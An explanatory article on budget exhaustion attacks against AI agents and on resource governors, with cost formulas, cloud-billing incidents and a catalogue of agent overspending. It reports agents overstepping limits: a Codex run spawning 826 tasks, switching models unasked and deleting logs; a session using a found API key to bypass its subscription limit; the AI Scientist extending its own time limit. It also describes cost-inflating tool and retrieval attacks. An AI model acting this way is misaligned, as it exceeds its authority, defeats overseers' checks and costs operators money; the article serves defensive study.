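# Budget exhaustion attacks on autonomous AI agents and the design of resource governors

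## What an AI agent spends and how the cost of a run grows

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Companies and individuals use agents to write code, search the web, reconcile accounts and buy things. One task may take a single pass through this loop or several hundred. Nearly every pass costs money, because model providers charge for the text a model reads and writes, and many tools have their own fees.

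In a budget exhaustion attack, an attacker steers an agent into useless work until the agent has spent the money for its task. A bug can have the same effect, and so can an agent that keeps retrying something that will never succeed. The usual defence is a resource governor, the part of a system that meters consumption and refuses, slows or stops work at set limits. Those limits are hard to choose because a run that costs ten times the average may be an attack or a difficult job that needs the money.

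### One step of the loop

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the request to the final stop. Each step begins when the host, the operator-controlled software around the model, assembles the context. The context is all the text the model receives in that call: standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request and whatever the host has kept from earlier steps. The provider counts this text in tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one) and bills it as input.

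The model then writes its output, which usually costs several times as much per token as input. Part of that output may be hidden reasoning, which the model produces before it answers and the user never sees. Providers generally bill this reasoning as output too.

If the output contains a tool call (a request for an outside action such as a search, a command or a payment), the host carries it out, which adds other costs. According to Prompt Security, a security software vendor, these include paid search and data services, database queries, image and audio generation, background jobs, retries, and the sandboxes (isolated machines) in which agents run code. A machine rented by the minute also costs money while it waits for the model.

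Then the host adds the tool's result to the context and makes the next call. In most designs it has to resend earlier results, because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. If step nine depends on what step three found, the text from step three has to be in the input again. Some hosts rebuild this history themselves and others leave it with the provider, but Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Persistent Billable State* that either arrangement can carry old tool results into later billable input. The provider may therefore charge for one search result at every later call, even if the model needed it only once.

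### How the bill grows with the number of calls

Let P be the number of tokens in the starting context and T the average length of a tool result that the host keeps. The first call reads P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and call number N reads P + (N−1)T. Over the whole run P occurs N times, and T occurs 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N−1) times, which comes to N(N−1)/2. The total input is therefore

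N·P + N(N−1)/2 · T

Zhang and colleagues use the same expression. It leaves out the model's own messages, which hosts usually keep as well. Adding their average length to T accounts for them.

Suppose P is 5,000 tokens, T is 2,000, and input costs an illustrative $3 per million tokens. The starting context is a reasonable size. Zhang and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, showing that the average sequence grew from under 2,000 tokens at the end of 2023 to over 5,400 two years later.

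| Calls in the run | Input of the last call (tokens) | Total input (tokens) | Cost without caching | Cost if repeated text costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,000 | 140,000 | $0.42 | $0.10 |
| 25 | 53,000 | 725,000 | $2.18 | $0.36 |
| 50 | 103,000 | 2.7 million | $8.10 | $1.09 |
| 100 | 203,000 | 10.4 million | $31.20 | $3.67 |
| 200 | 403,000 | 40.8 million | $122.40 | $13.33 |

Doubling a run from 50 calls to 100 multiplies the uncached bill by 3.85, and the multiplier approaches four for longer runs. The kept results cause nearly all of this growth. They make up half of the cumulative input after six calls and about nine tenths after 50. The 50-call run contains only 103,000 tokens of distinct input, but the provider bills for about 26 times that many. Two separate 50-call runs would cost $16.20 in total, roughly half the price of one 100-call run.

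The last column of the table allows for caching. Many providers store their processing of text that a model has already read and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. The 90% discount used here is an assumption, and real discounts depend on the provider and on whether the cache has expired. Even with a discount this large, cost grows faster than the number of calls, and doubling the run from 50 calls to 100 multiplies the cost by about 3.4.

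A host can stop the context from growing by dropping old results, but a later step may need them. Otherwise, the context grows until it reaches the model's size limit or the run ends.

Either input or output can dominate the bill, depending on the run, so an operator who meters only one can miss most of the spending. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats output as typically the main driver of fees and computing load, and the growth of input as a side effect of longer runs. In the fifty-call example, however, uncached input costs $8.10, while output costs only 38 cents if each call writes 500 tokens at an assumed $15 per million. The paper studies attacks that make the model write at great length at every step. Fifty calls that each reached the paper's experimental limit of 16,384 output tokens would cost about $12.30 in output alone at the same price.

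The formula also helps in interpreting published amplification factors, which divide consumption under attack by a baseline. Zhang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues measure different quantities against different baselines, so their factors can't be compared directly. Zhang and colleagues divide the total input of a run by the input of its first call, which gives even the harmless fifty-call run above a factor of 540 and the hundred-call run a factor of 2,080. Zhou and colleagues divide the output under attack by the output for the same queries with a benign tool, so an undisturbed run has a factor of 1.

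### Who can run up the bill, and who pays it

The most obvious attacker is the user who types the request. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier attacks, such as Engorgio and Auto-DoS, in which a hostile prompt makes a model produce an extremely long answer. In a plain chatbot, the provider's cap on how many tokens a model may write in one call limits the damage. An agent run of n calls can produce up to n times that many tokens.

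Someone who writes a web page or document can also raise the cost of a run, without direct access to the agent, if the agent retrieves the text. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Overthink, a technique that Kumar and colleagues published in 2025. It plants decoy reasoning problems in retrieved text. The model produces more hidden reasoning but its final answer stays correct, so the user has no reason to complain.

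Tool suppliers can raise the cost of a run more directly. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard under which a supplier runs a server that describes its functions and returns results in an agreed form. The protocol standardises the exchange but lets the host decide how much of each result to include in later model calls. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who controls what an approved tool returns can carry out the attack without a password, access to the victim's machine, or influence over the model or its provider. An oversized result can match the declared format and look relevant to the task, and the host will then keep it, which adds to the cost of each later call.

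Sometimes an agent overspends on its own. The model chooses its next action based on the text in its context, which doesn't include the running cost unless the host adds it. Zhang and colleagues call this "local cost blindness". One more search can look reasonable at every step, even long after the run has cost more than its result is worth.

Whoever holds the accounts with the model provider and the paid services, usually the operator, pays for the run. A business that sells its agent for a flat monthly fee absorbs the excess, while one that bills for metered usage passes it on to its customers. Operators who run a model on their own hardware pay for the electricity and have less capacity for other users. The person who caused the spending may pay almost nothing. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, classes this as an asymmetry because the adversary makes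 a product consume excessive resources without doing equivalent work.

### Denial of wallet and budget exhaustion

Denial of wallet is an attack that makes the victim pay for useless metered work. The name plays on denial of service, an older attack that floods a system until it stops responding. Zhang and colleagues credit Kelly and colleagues with formalising the idea for serverless computing, a form of cloud hosting in which customers pay each time their code runs. Budget exhaustion means using up the allowance for a run or an account before the legitimate work is done.

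The two terms describe the effects of the same attack on operators with and without a spending limit. Suppose that in the fifty-call task, which costs $8.10 without caching, a hostile tool returns 6,000 tokens per call instead of 2,000. An operator with no limit pays $22.80 for the finished task, or more if the tool can also prolong the run. An operator with a $10 limit, which looked comfortable for a task of this size, reaches it after 33 calls. That operator loses less money but pays $10 for a task that stopped two thirds of the way through. Raising the limit to $25 would let this run finish, but it would also let every future attacker spend up to $25.

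A hard cap stops further spending when the total reaches a set limit, whereas an alert only reports that the total has passed some figure, and spending continues until a person or another program acts. Alerts never kill a legitimate run, but how much the agent spends before it is stopped depends on its rate of spending and the response time. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which an accounting agent that was not under attack made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, or over $800 a minute. Someone who read an alert promptly but took 15 minutes to find the right switch would have let through another $12,000 or so. A hard cap avoids this delay if the host checks it before each call.

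### Unbounded consumption in the OWASP Top 10

Security practitioners usually class these attacks under the broader category of "unbounded consumption". The term comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose ranked lists of software risks many developers use as a checklist. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers any application built on a large language model (LLM) that lets users run the model excessively and without control. The consequences it lists include financial loss, denial of service, and theft of a model by copying its behaviour. Such theft need not involve the victim's budget.

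OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026, drawing on hundreds of security experts and thousands of real incidents. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP attributes the rise to the resources and costs of tackling the problem. Invicti, a security vendor, adds that the new entry puts more weight on cost asymmetry and on the resources that reasoning models consume. The rank is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen, since OWASP puts prompt injection (text that makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend) first while acknowledging that a ranking by raw incident counts would leave it out of the top ten.

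One measure OWASP advises, according to Infosecurity Magazine, is a quota on the number of requests a source can make in a given period. For a chatbot, where one request means roughly one model call, this is almost a spending limit. For an agent, it limits how many runs start but not how much each run costs. A hundred requests an hour cost $810 if every run takes fifty calls, as in the example above, and $3,120 if every run takes a hundred.

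## Attacks and accidents that ran up cloud bills

Cloud customers had this problem years before companies began running agents. A company with its own servers has fixed capacity, so a flood of hostile requests slows its website or takes it offline. A company that rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud can let the provider add machines as traffic rises, and it pays for what it uses. The same flood then leaves the website running, but the company pays for the machines added to handle it.

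### From economic denial of sustainability to denial of wallet

Christofer Hoff, then chief security architect at the IT company Unisys, named this "economic denial of sustainability" in a blog post. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) dates the post to November 2008. Two months later, *Cloud Attack* (Cohen, 2009) quoted Hoff's main claim, that an attacker could multiply a customer's bill with traffic "that could be disguised easily as legitimate use of the service".

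Several people who replied to Cohen thought the idea was old. One compared it to click fraud, in which someone runs up an advertiser's costs with fake clicks, but pointed out two differences. Search companies accepted responsibility for stopping fake clicks, while Amazon left the risk with its customers. Advertisers could also lose only what they had paid in advance. Another person relayed a remark from a speech that AWS users who launched huge numbers of machines had mostly done so because of a software error. Hoff conceded in the thread that the attack wasn't particularly new, but argued that most businesses couldn't detect it and expected their provider to do so.

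In *Pros and Cons of Cloud Computing in dealing with DDoS*, a discussion on a network operators' mailing list, one participant said customers could easily avoid paying for attack traffic by renegotiating their contracts. That only works if somebody can identify the attack traffic. This is hard with the attack that Idziorek and Tannian (2011) called fraudulent resource consumption in *Exploiting Cloud Utility Models for Profit and Ruin*. The attacker sends well-formed requests over a long period, and these differ from a real visitor's requests only in intent.

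Idziorek (2012), in a dissertation with the same title, proposed three measures for detecting the attack and a way to identify the machines behind it. In the experiments, attackers who hadn't seen the site's earlier traffic logs struggled to imitate normal visitors. Idziorek also explained that customers were contractually required to pay for everything their rented systems consumed, whether or not the use was in good faith.

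Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, gave the first academic analysis of the problem in serverless computing. They knew of no publicly recorded attack, so they built a small test platform and calculated what its workload would have cost on four commercial clouds. They also showed that an attacker can raise the cost of each call as well as the number of calls. A function that shrinks uploaded images took 0.24 seconds on their smallest test image and 9.9 seconds on their largest.

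In their main scenario, 1,000 hijacked computers each send 2,000 requests an hour to such a function, which would cost the owner roughly $40,000 a month. No single computer would stand out, though together they would send more than 500 requests a second. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a start-up might mistake this traffic for growth and invest because of it.

The attack needs about 1.4 billion calls a month because each call costs less than three thousandths of a cent. Calls to AI models cost far more. The fifty-call agent run in the earlier example costs $8.10, as much as nearly 300,000 of these function calls, so an attacker targeting an agent can do comparable damage with much less traffic.

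Kelly and colleagues also warned that timeouts and request throttles turn the attack back into an ordinary denial of service, and that a fixed limit on the request rate can shut out real customers during a surge.

### Paying for refused requests

In 2024 the software engineer Maciej Pocwierz created a private bucket (a named container for files) on Amazon's S3 storage service and uploaded a few test files. Two days later the bill was over $1,300. *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode* (Pocwierz, 2024) traces the charge to nearly 100 million attempts to write to the bucket in a single day. A popular open-source tool had the same bucket name as a placeholder in its default settings, so every installation that kept the defaults was trying to save its backups there.

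S3 refused these requests, but Amazon charged for them anyway, and AWS support confirmed that this was expected behaviour. Over half of the bill came from a region where Pocwierz had no bucket, because requests that don't specify a region go there first and the bucket's owner pays extra for the redirection. According to Willison (2024), Amazon charged $5 per million write requests whether it accepted or refused them, and refunded Pocwierz as an exception.

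Nobody had attacked Pocwierz, but the case showed that anyone who knew a bucket's name could run up its owner's bill without a password. Commenters quoted in InfoQ's *Amazon S3 Unauthorized Request Billing Issue* (2024) objected that Amazon had never told customers to keep those names secret. Even the "requester pays" setting, which normally bills the sender, didn't cover refused requests.

In 2024, AWS stopped charging S3 bucket owners for "access denied" responses to requests from outside their account or organisation. Amazon announced the change on May 13, and AWS marked its completion on August 19 with *Amazon S3 no longer charges for several HTTP error codes* (2024). AWS still bills owners for other requests that fail because of an error by the sender, with some listed exceptions. This case was unusually easy to fix because S3 had already identified the requests as unauthorised when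 it refused them, whereas a provider gets no such signal from fraudulent resource consumption.

### Functions that trigger themselves

AWS Lambda is a serverless platform that runs a customer's function when a chosen event occurs, such as a message or file arriving. If the function writes its output to the place that triggers it, each run starts another. Ordinary coding mistakes can also multiply runs. In Cloudsoft's *The curious case of the spiralling AWS Lambda bill*, a function scheduled to run hourly ran about 15,000 times an hour because of its own code. It used 176 hours of computing time every hour and did no useful work.

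AWS (2023) introduced a check that stops such loops. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, each event carries a count of how many times it has already led to a run of the function. Amazon's software library raises the count when the function sends the event on to another supported service. After about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda blocks the next one. Runs started by other triggers continue as normal. If the customer has set up a queue for failed events, Lambda can put the blocked event there for a person to examine, so the work isn't necessarily lost.

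The check is free and on by default, but it needs a recent version of the library and misses any loop that passes through an unsupported service, such as Amazon's DynamoDB database. AWS extended the check to loops through S3 fifteen months after the launch (AWS, 2024) and to all its commercial regions at the end of August (AWS, 2026).

Counting limits the length of a chain rather than the total number of runs. If each run sent out two events and each event carried its own count, sixteen rounds would allow 65,535 runs. The default also stops functions that customers made recursive on purpose. Customers can switch the check off for a function, but then an accidental loop in that function continues.

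### Stolen and exposed keys

The largest recent bills come from stolen API keys. An API key is a string of characters that identifies the account to charge, so anyone with a copy may be able to spend the owner's money. Security companies call the theft of access to AI models "LLMjacking". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars and describes underground markets for the credentials. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026), fraudulent charges have exceeded $100,000 a day. The victim's bill is a by-product, since the thieves generally want to use the models or resell access.

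Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports that attackers stole an API key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in March 2026. They used $600,000 worth of credits, and nobody noticed for weeks. METR wasn't paying for the credits, so it didn't bear the loss, but it may also have had one less reason to watch the account.

Smaller companies had to deal with the charges themselves. In February 2026 someone used a stolen key to run Google's Gemini models on the account of three developers in Mexico, who normally spent $180 a month. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the charges reached $82,314.44 in 48 hours. At the time of Maruccia's article, *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, the developers said Google had not offered to adjust the bill.

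Some owners had published their keys without realising that anyone could use them to run up charges. Developers routinely put keys for Google services such as Maps, or for its app platform Firebase, into web pages. If a project later enabled Gemini, an old key without restrictions could be used to make model calls billed to that project. This happened to a developer, zanbezi, who had added one small AI feature to a year-old project and reported the charges on Google's forum in *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*. Google's support team classed the charges as valid because they came from the customer's own project, and refused to adjust the bill. A Google employee then offered to look at the case, but two weeks after sending the details, zanbezi was still waiting for an answer.

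A Korean start-up replied in the same thread that it had been billed more than $67,000. In another post, *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, the key belonged to a prototype that had been idle for months. Google's automated systems suspended that project only after the spike.

| Account | Charge | Period | Average per hour | Spent in ten minutes at that rate |
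|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers in Mexico | $82,314 | 48 hours | $1,700 | $290 |
| Korean start-up | over $67,000 | 19 hours | $3,500 | $590 |
| zanbezi | over €54,000 | 13 hours | €4,200 | €690 |
| Idle prototype | about $6,000 | 40 minutes | $9,000 | $1,500 |

Victims reported most of these figures themselves, and people whose charges a provider quietly cancels have less reason to post about them. The cases therefore show how fast charges can build up, but they are poor evidence of how often such bills occur or how often providers waive them.

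### Why budget alerts came too late

zanbezi had set a budget alert at €80 and had a second alert for unusual costs. At the average rate of the attack, €80 lasted a little over a minute. Both alerts arrived a few hours late, and when the team reacted the recorded cost was about €28,000. The bill then rose to more than €54,000 as delayed usage data came in. Nearly half of the final charge was missing from the figures the team had when it stepped in.

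Such delays are common because a provider's billing system compiles usage records after the work is done. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner of a Brazilian tyre shop waited ten hours for the data behind a $14,000 bill in June 2026. AWS says Lambda's emails about loops can take up to three and a half hours to arrive, but this delay does less harm because Lambda has already blocked the loop.

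Some of these bills also grew overnight, when nobody was awake to act on an alert. One student set a £5 alert before starting a four-hour job to train a model on old chat messages, and woke up to a charge of £11,550. The first mistake listed in the student's post, *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, is believing that a Google Cloud budget alert would stop the job.

The start-up Milkie Way ran up $72,000 on Google Cloud during internal tests in March 2020. According to *Google Cloud (over)Run*, the company's billing budget was $7. The founder's account, *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*, describes how the company nearly went bankrupt before launching a product.

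### Account caps and the reluctance to cut customers off

Google now has hard caps for the Gemini API. The employee who answered zanbezi said that, by default, Google cuts off accounts in the lowest paid tier once they spend $250 in a month, and that customers can set a lower cap for each project. Google had also just begun requiring new US customers to pay in advance, and was extending this to other countries. Prepayment gives these customers the protection that advertisers already had in 2009, when Cohen's correspondent made the comparison with click fraud.

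The caps depend on usage data that is about ten minutes old, so spending can exceed them. The idle prototype ran up charges of about $150 a minute. At that rate, the charges would have reached a $250 cap in under two minutes and continued for another ten, for a total of about $1,750. That is seven times the cap, but less than a third of what the attack actually cost.

Elsewhere, the standard advice is still to set alerts and test carefully. For loops that Lambda can't detect, AWS recommends usage alarms, billing alarms and a service that looks for unusual costs, all of which notify the customer. Firebase's *Avoid surprise bills* advises developers to test their code on a local emulator before releasing it, which can catch a runaway function but doesn't protect against a stolen key.

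Cloud providers had some good reasons to avoid hard caps. A shop that suddenly becomes popular can have the same usage graph as one under attack, and a provider that cuts off the popular shop causes an outage. Some charges are also hard to stop safely. Stored files cost money for as long as they exist, so a strict cap on a whole cloud account would eventually require deleting the customer's data. The providers' incentives probably mattered too, since their contracts made customers liable for the excess and providers could grant refunds case by case.

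An account-wide monthly cap also lets an attacker cause an outage. If someone with a stolen key uses up the $250 on the second of the month, the owner's application has no model until the owner raises the cap or the month ends. Restricting or replacing the key stops that attacker, but it doesn't help against the hostile tools that Zhang and colleagues study, because the agent that calls them is spending with its owner's valid key. If all of an operator's agents share one account cap, a single run prolonged by such a tool can use up the money for every other run.

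## How agents overspend without an attacker

An agent can use up a shared budget with no hostile tool or stolen key involved. It may retry a call that will never succeed, keep revising its plan, pass a task to another agent that passes it back, or start copies of itself. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 public reports about such overspending and the missing controls behind it, and counts 63 as confirmed incidents.

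### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Khan, an independent researcher, compiled the catalogue alongside a budget-tracking library meant to prevent some of these failures. The reports come from GitHub, where developers publish code and discuss its faults in public threads called issues. Khan began with agent software that at least 1,000 users had starred, and kept 21 projects that either offered a budget setting or had an issue about runaway spending. Khan then found candidate issues by searching for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". To qualify, an issue had to include a dollar loss or an inflated token count, describe specifically how the failure happened, or show a maintainer acknowledging the wider problem.

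In the 63 confirmed incidents, a user reported an overrun with symptoms that others could reproduce. The other 47 entries include 28 in which maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control and five borderline cases. Khan sorted all 110 into clusters by mechanism:

| Cluster | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
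| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Context growth | 13 | 7 |
| Storage growth | 13 | 5 |
| Missing budget mechanism | 12 | 6 |
| Fan-out to sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings silently dropped on the way to the provider | 6 | 3 |
| Costly images and other media | 6 | 2 |

These counts are rough. When a second person sorted the same entries, agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.44 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two raters agreed well only on cost visibility and media. Khan also reports a kappa of 0.837 for a different set of labels, such as whether a bug had been fixed, but this doesn't validate the clusters or the split that produces the figure of 63. Khan says nobody can recover that figure by filtering the published labels. The dates are also a problem, because the two main searches, which supplied 109 entries, took place in summer and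 autumn 2025, yet 15 entries date from 2026.

A bigger limitation is that Khan chose projects partly because they had reports of this kind. The catalogue is therefore evidence that the same failures recur in software by different developers, but it can't be used to estimate what share of runs overspend, and Khan doesn't claim that it can. Khan also checked 20 popular agent projects chosen without filtering for cost problems, read 186 of their issues and found likely cases in 12 projects. This makes it less likely that the original 21 were unusual. But only one person classified these issues, often from the title and first comment alone, and a project counted as affected even if only one of its thousands of users had the problem.

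One user reported the largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150, which makes up most of the total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Companies that lose far more may have little reason to describe it in a public thread, and the catalogue leaves out closed commercial products.

Maintainers often fixed a reported bug within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. Khan's collection was built from complaints, which would rarely mention prevented overruns, so it provides little evidence of how well existing limits work.

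### Retrying a failed call

An agent instructed to finish its task may retry after both temporary and permanent failures. Retrying can work if a server was overloaded for a few seconds, but it won't help if a tool can't read a damaged record.

Each attempt costs more than the failed tool call because it also requires another model call. The last call of the ten-call run in the earlier table reads 23,000 tokens. Suppose the tool call that follows fails a hundred times and each failure adds 300 tokens to the context. The hundred extra model calls read 3.8 million tokens and cost $11.45 without caching, compared with 42 cents for the ten useful calls before them.

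Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed request. If a tool's network library tries each request three times, the tool calls that library up to three times, and the model calls the tool ten times, the service receives 90 requests, but the model's context shows only ten failures.

A failure of this kind led the accounting agent to run up $50,000 in under an hour. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reported the case, and Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) brought it to wider attention. The details here come from Churchill's retelling. A global financial services company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent found a corrupted null value (a field that should have been properly empty but wasn't), and its formatting tool failed on the record. The agent then kept trying to force a correction,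 and each attempt set off another burst of paid calls.

More than 15,000 calls in under an hour is over four a second. A model that had to read each result before choosing its next action would struggle to keep up that pace, which fits the description of bursts. The calls averaged about $3.30 each, twenty times the average in the fifty-call example, so they were probably not ordinary model calls with modest contexts. The agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions before anyone caught it.

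Churchill argues that the agent should have stopped at an error it couldn't resolve and passed the record to a person. That would have done little harm in this case, leaving the company with one unreconciled record. A low limit on retries does more harm when failures are temporary. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, an agent limited to three attempts abandons one call in eight, while an agent limited to ten abandons about one in a thousand. With a 10% chance per attempt, all ten attempts fail about 35% of the time. During an outage the attempts aren't independent, and waiting a few minutes helps more than sending another fifty requests.

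The software around the model can also get stuck. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user of the company's coding agent, Codex, describes 25,000 calls that produced no results and a session that restarted 76 times. The user concluded that the client program couldn't hold a stable context and kept retrying. Even a model that always gave up at the right time wouldn't have prevented those retries.

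### Re-planning without a stopping condition

An agent can also waste money when every call succeeds. In most designs, a run ends when the model writes an answer instead of calling another tool. That works for a task with a clear end, such as making a failing test pass. But when the task is to improve a document or research a market thoroughly, the model can always find another change to make or another source to check.

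When a long run brings the context close to the model's size limit, many hosts replace the older part with a summary, a process developers call compaction. If the summary omits the fact that a step is finished, the agent may repeat that step. The repeated work fills the context, the host compacts it again, and the new summary may omit the same information.

*Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes an agent that planned or carried out the same steps over and over and used up the user's entire weekly allowance. The user suspected a compaction loop. This was a guess from outside, but Khan's two Claude Code entries also involve compaction loops, and the activity log of one refers to at least ten similar issues that users filed between August and December 2025.

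So compaction shortens the context but can make the run longer. Khan quotes a maintainer of smolagents, another agent framework, who had decided against shortening the record of earlier steps because "that would introduce silent errors". But keeping the full record can make individual calls very large. The largest call in the catalogue, from a component meant to observe an agent's work, took in up to two million tokens.

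Agents can also overspend while waiting. During a two-hour build, an agent may make a new model call every minute to check whether the build has finished. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, by the software company Relux Works, traces heavy use of Codex to this behaviour. In "goal mode", Codex restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn and requires a live check as proof that it is still waiting. Only one of the available models has a tool for pausing.

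Of the 3,808 sessions in the company's archive, the 52 that used goal mode consumed half of all input tokens, averaging about 72 times as many per session as the rest. Some of that gap must reflect harder tasks, since people choose goal mode for long jobs, but the tokens used while waiting are wasted however hard the task is. With a context of 300,000 tokens and the prices used earlier, one check costs 90 cents, or nine cents with caching. Checking every minute for eight hours costs $43 even with caching.

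A limit on the number of steps would end all of these runs, and many frameworks have one, but what happens to the work when a run reaches the limit is less settled. Khan found that a maintainer of OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, when asked about ending gracefully at the limit, had replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now". Another entry concerns Pydantic AI, whose documentation included a multi-agent example that failed because it hit the framework's default token limit.

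### Two agents handing work back and forth

Suppose one agent writes reports and another reviews them. The reviewer must ask for more evidence, and the writer must stay under two pages. Both can follow their instructions on every pass without ever producing a draft that meets both requirements. Unless some part of the system can accept an imperfect draft, the exchange continues until the money or the context window runs out.

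A step limit can miss this if the host restarts the count whenever an agent receives the task. If the limit is 25 calls per turn and each turn uses five, forty hand-offs produce 200 calls, but the count never goes above five. If both agents work from one shared conversation, those calls cost the same as the 200-call run in the earlier table, $122.40 without caching. Giving each turn a fresh context reduces the cost to $5.40, but then neither agent can see that the reviewer has already made the same objection twenty times.

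Khan's catalogue has no cluster for hand-off loops. An incident could fit under retry loops, context growth or fan-out to sub-agents, so the counts don't show how common hand-off loops are, even among the reported cases. Limiting the total number of hand-offs in a run would stop the loop, but it would also stop a difficult report that needed one more round of review.

### Agents that start more agents

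The first three kinds of overspending add calls one after another, but an agent that can start sub-agents can multiply them. If each agent starts b others, and this continues for d generations, the total number of agents is 1 + b + b² + … + b^d. Multiplying this sum by b and subtracting the original sum leaves b^(d+1) − 1. For any b above 1, the total is therefore

(b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

If each agent starts four children, down to a depth of four, the tree has 341 agents, 256 of them in the last generation. One more generation would bring the total to 1,365. If each of the 341 agents makes ten calls, at a total of 42 cents per agent, the tree costs $143. If each makes fifty calls, it costs about $2,760. Agents in the same generation can work at the same time, so most of the spending may occur in the last few minutes.

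Sub-agents can also save money. In the earlier example, a single run of 100 calls costs $31.20. If a parent instead makes ten calls and gives ten sub-agents ten calls each, the total is $4.62, provided that each sub-agent starts with a short context and returns a short result. Banning sub-agents would prevent runaway trees but make some legitimate jobs several times more expensive.

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a Codex run on July 10, 2026, in which a user asked the agent to check the user interface of one part of a product. The agent created 826 child tasks and expanded the job into server infrastructure, login systems, audits and release work. It also switched from GPT-5.5 to the more capable GPT-5.6 without asking the user to confirm. The user had no spending cap or alert.

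The $78,000 is an estimate, although the headline presents it as the amount spent. It is hard to check because the agent deleted most of its logs, and the roughly 2,550 older threads that survived on the user's machine contain descriptive data but not the raw record.

Counters on the user's machine recorded about 147.9 billion tokens for one group of 104 child tasks. At the illustrative price of $3 per million, those tokens would cost about $444,000, far more than the estimate for all 826 tasks. If nearly all were repeated text billed at a tenth of that price, they would cost about $44,000. The estimate is therefore plausible only if most of the tokens were cached or otherwise cheap.

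*GPT-5.6* ran into the same difficulty. It first described 9.31 billion tokens as billed, but the user later corrected the post because 97.9% of them were cached text that the client had sent again. At the illustrative prices, the correction reduces the estimated cost from about $27,900 to $3,300. Without an invoice, a cost estimate based on token counts from the user's own machine can be off by a factor of eight or more.

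Cross blames the lack of a depth or step limit. A depth limit might not have helped, because a parent that starts all 826 tasks itself creates a tree only one level deep. A limit on the total number of tasks would have worked regardless of the tree's shape.

Spending depends on the price of each sub-agent as well as the number. According to *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* (2026), the tool that Codex used to start sub-agents had no field for choosing a model or a level of reasoning. A parent running in GPT-5.6's expensive Sol Ultra mode therefore passed that mode on to every child, even for simple jobs that a cheaper model could do. The article also cites a report of Sol Ultra launching new Codex tasks from the command line instead of through the usual delegation feature. A governor that counted only uses of that feature would miss those tasks.

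### Agents that get around their own limits

Agents can also overspend through the code they write. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, an agent that carried out machine-learning research by itself, from idea to finished paper. In their paper on the system, Chris Lu and colleagues describe a run in which the agent wrote experiment code that relaunched itself, and Python processes piled up until the researchers intervened. In another run the agent changed the code to save a copy of the model after every training update, and the copies took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

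The script used machine time and disk space, so a meter that counts only tokens would have recorded almost none of its resource use. Once the script was running, it could start new copies without calling the language model again, much like the serverless functions described earlier, which could trigger themselves.

The AI Scientist also had a time limit for its experiments. When an experiment exceeded the limit, the agent sometimes tried to edit the code to extend it instead of making the experiment faster. Its job was to get the experiment to finish, it could edit code, and changing a number is easier than speeding up a program, so this behavior doesn't require any wish to escape control.

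Lu and colleagues recommended running the system in an isolated environment with restricted internet access and storage limits. They also found that the agent's freedom sometimes helped. They had forgotten to create a folder for the results in one of their experiment templates, and the agent noticed and fixed the error in every run that went on to produce a paper. A rule that stopped the agent at the first unexpected error would have prevented those papers.

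In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a Codex user describes a more expensive way around a limit. The user had divided a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions. When one reached the limit of the user's ChatGPT subscription, it wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-use API directly, using a key it found in a settings file in its working folder. The user says this took only the ordinary abilities of a coding agent, not an exploit.

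Billing records show that on July 19 the scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, for about $453. The user's card was recharged automatically three times. The subscription limit had worked as intended, but it covered only one of the two accounts the agent could access. The user had also set a $600 spending limit for the organisation, but the bill for July came to $812.47.

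## Attacks that keep an agent working longer

An attacker can deliberately trigger the same excessive retrying and double-checking that agents sometimes do by accident. In adversarial loop induction, the attacker controls something the agent reads, such as an email, a tool's description or a tool's result, and uses it to make another step look necessary. Because the model decides when the task is finished, a tool that keeps reporting its work as half done may be enough to keep the agent running.

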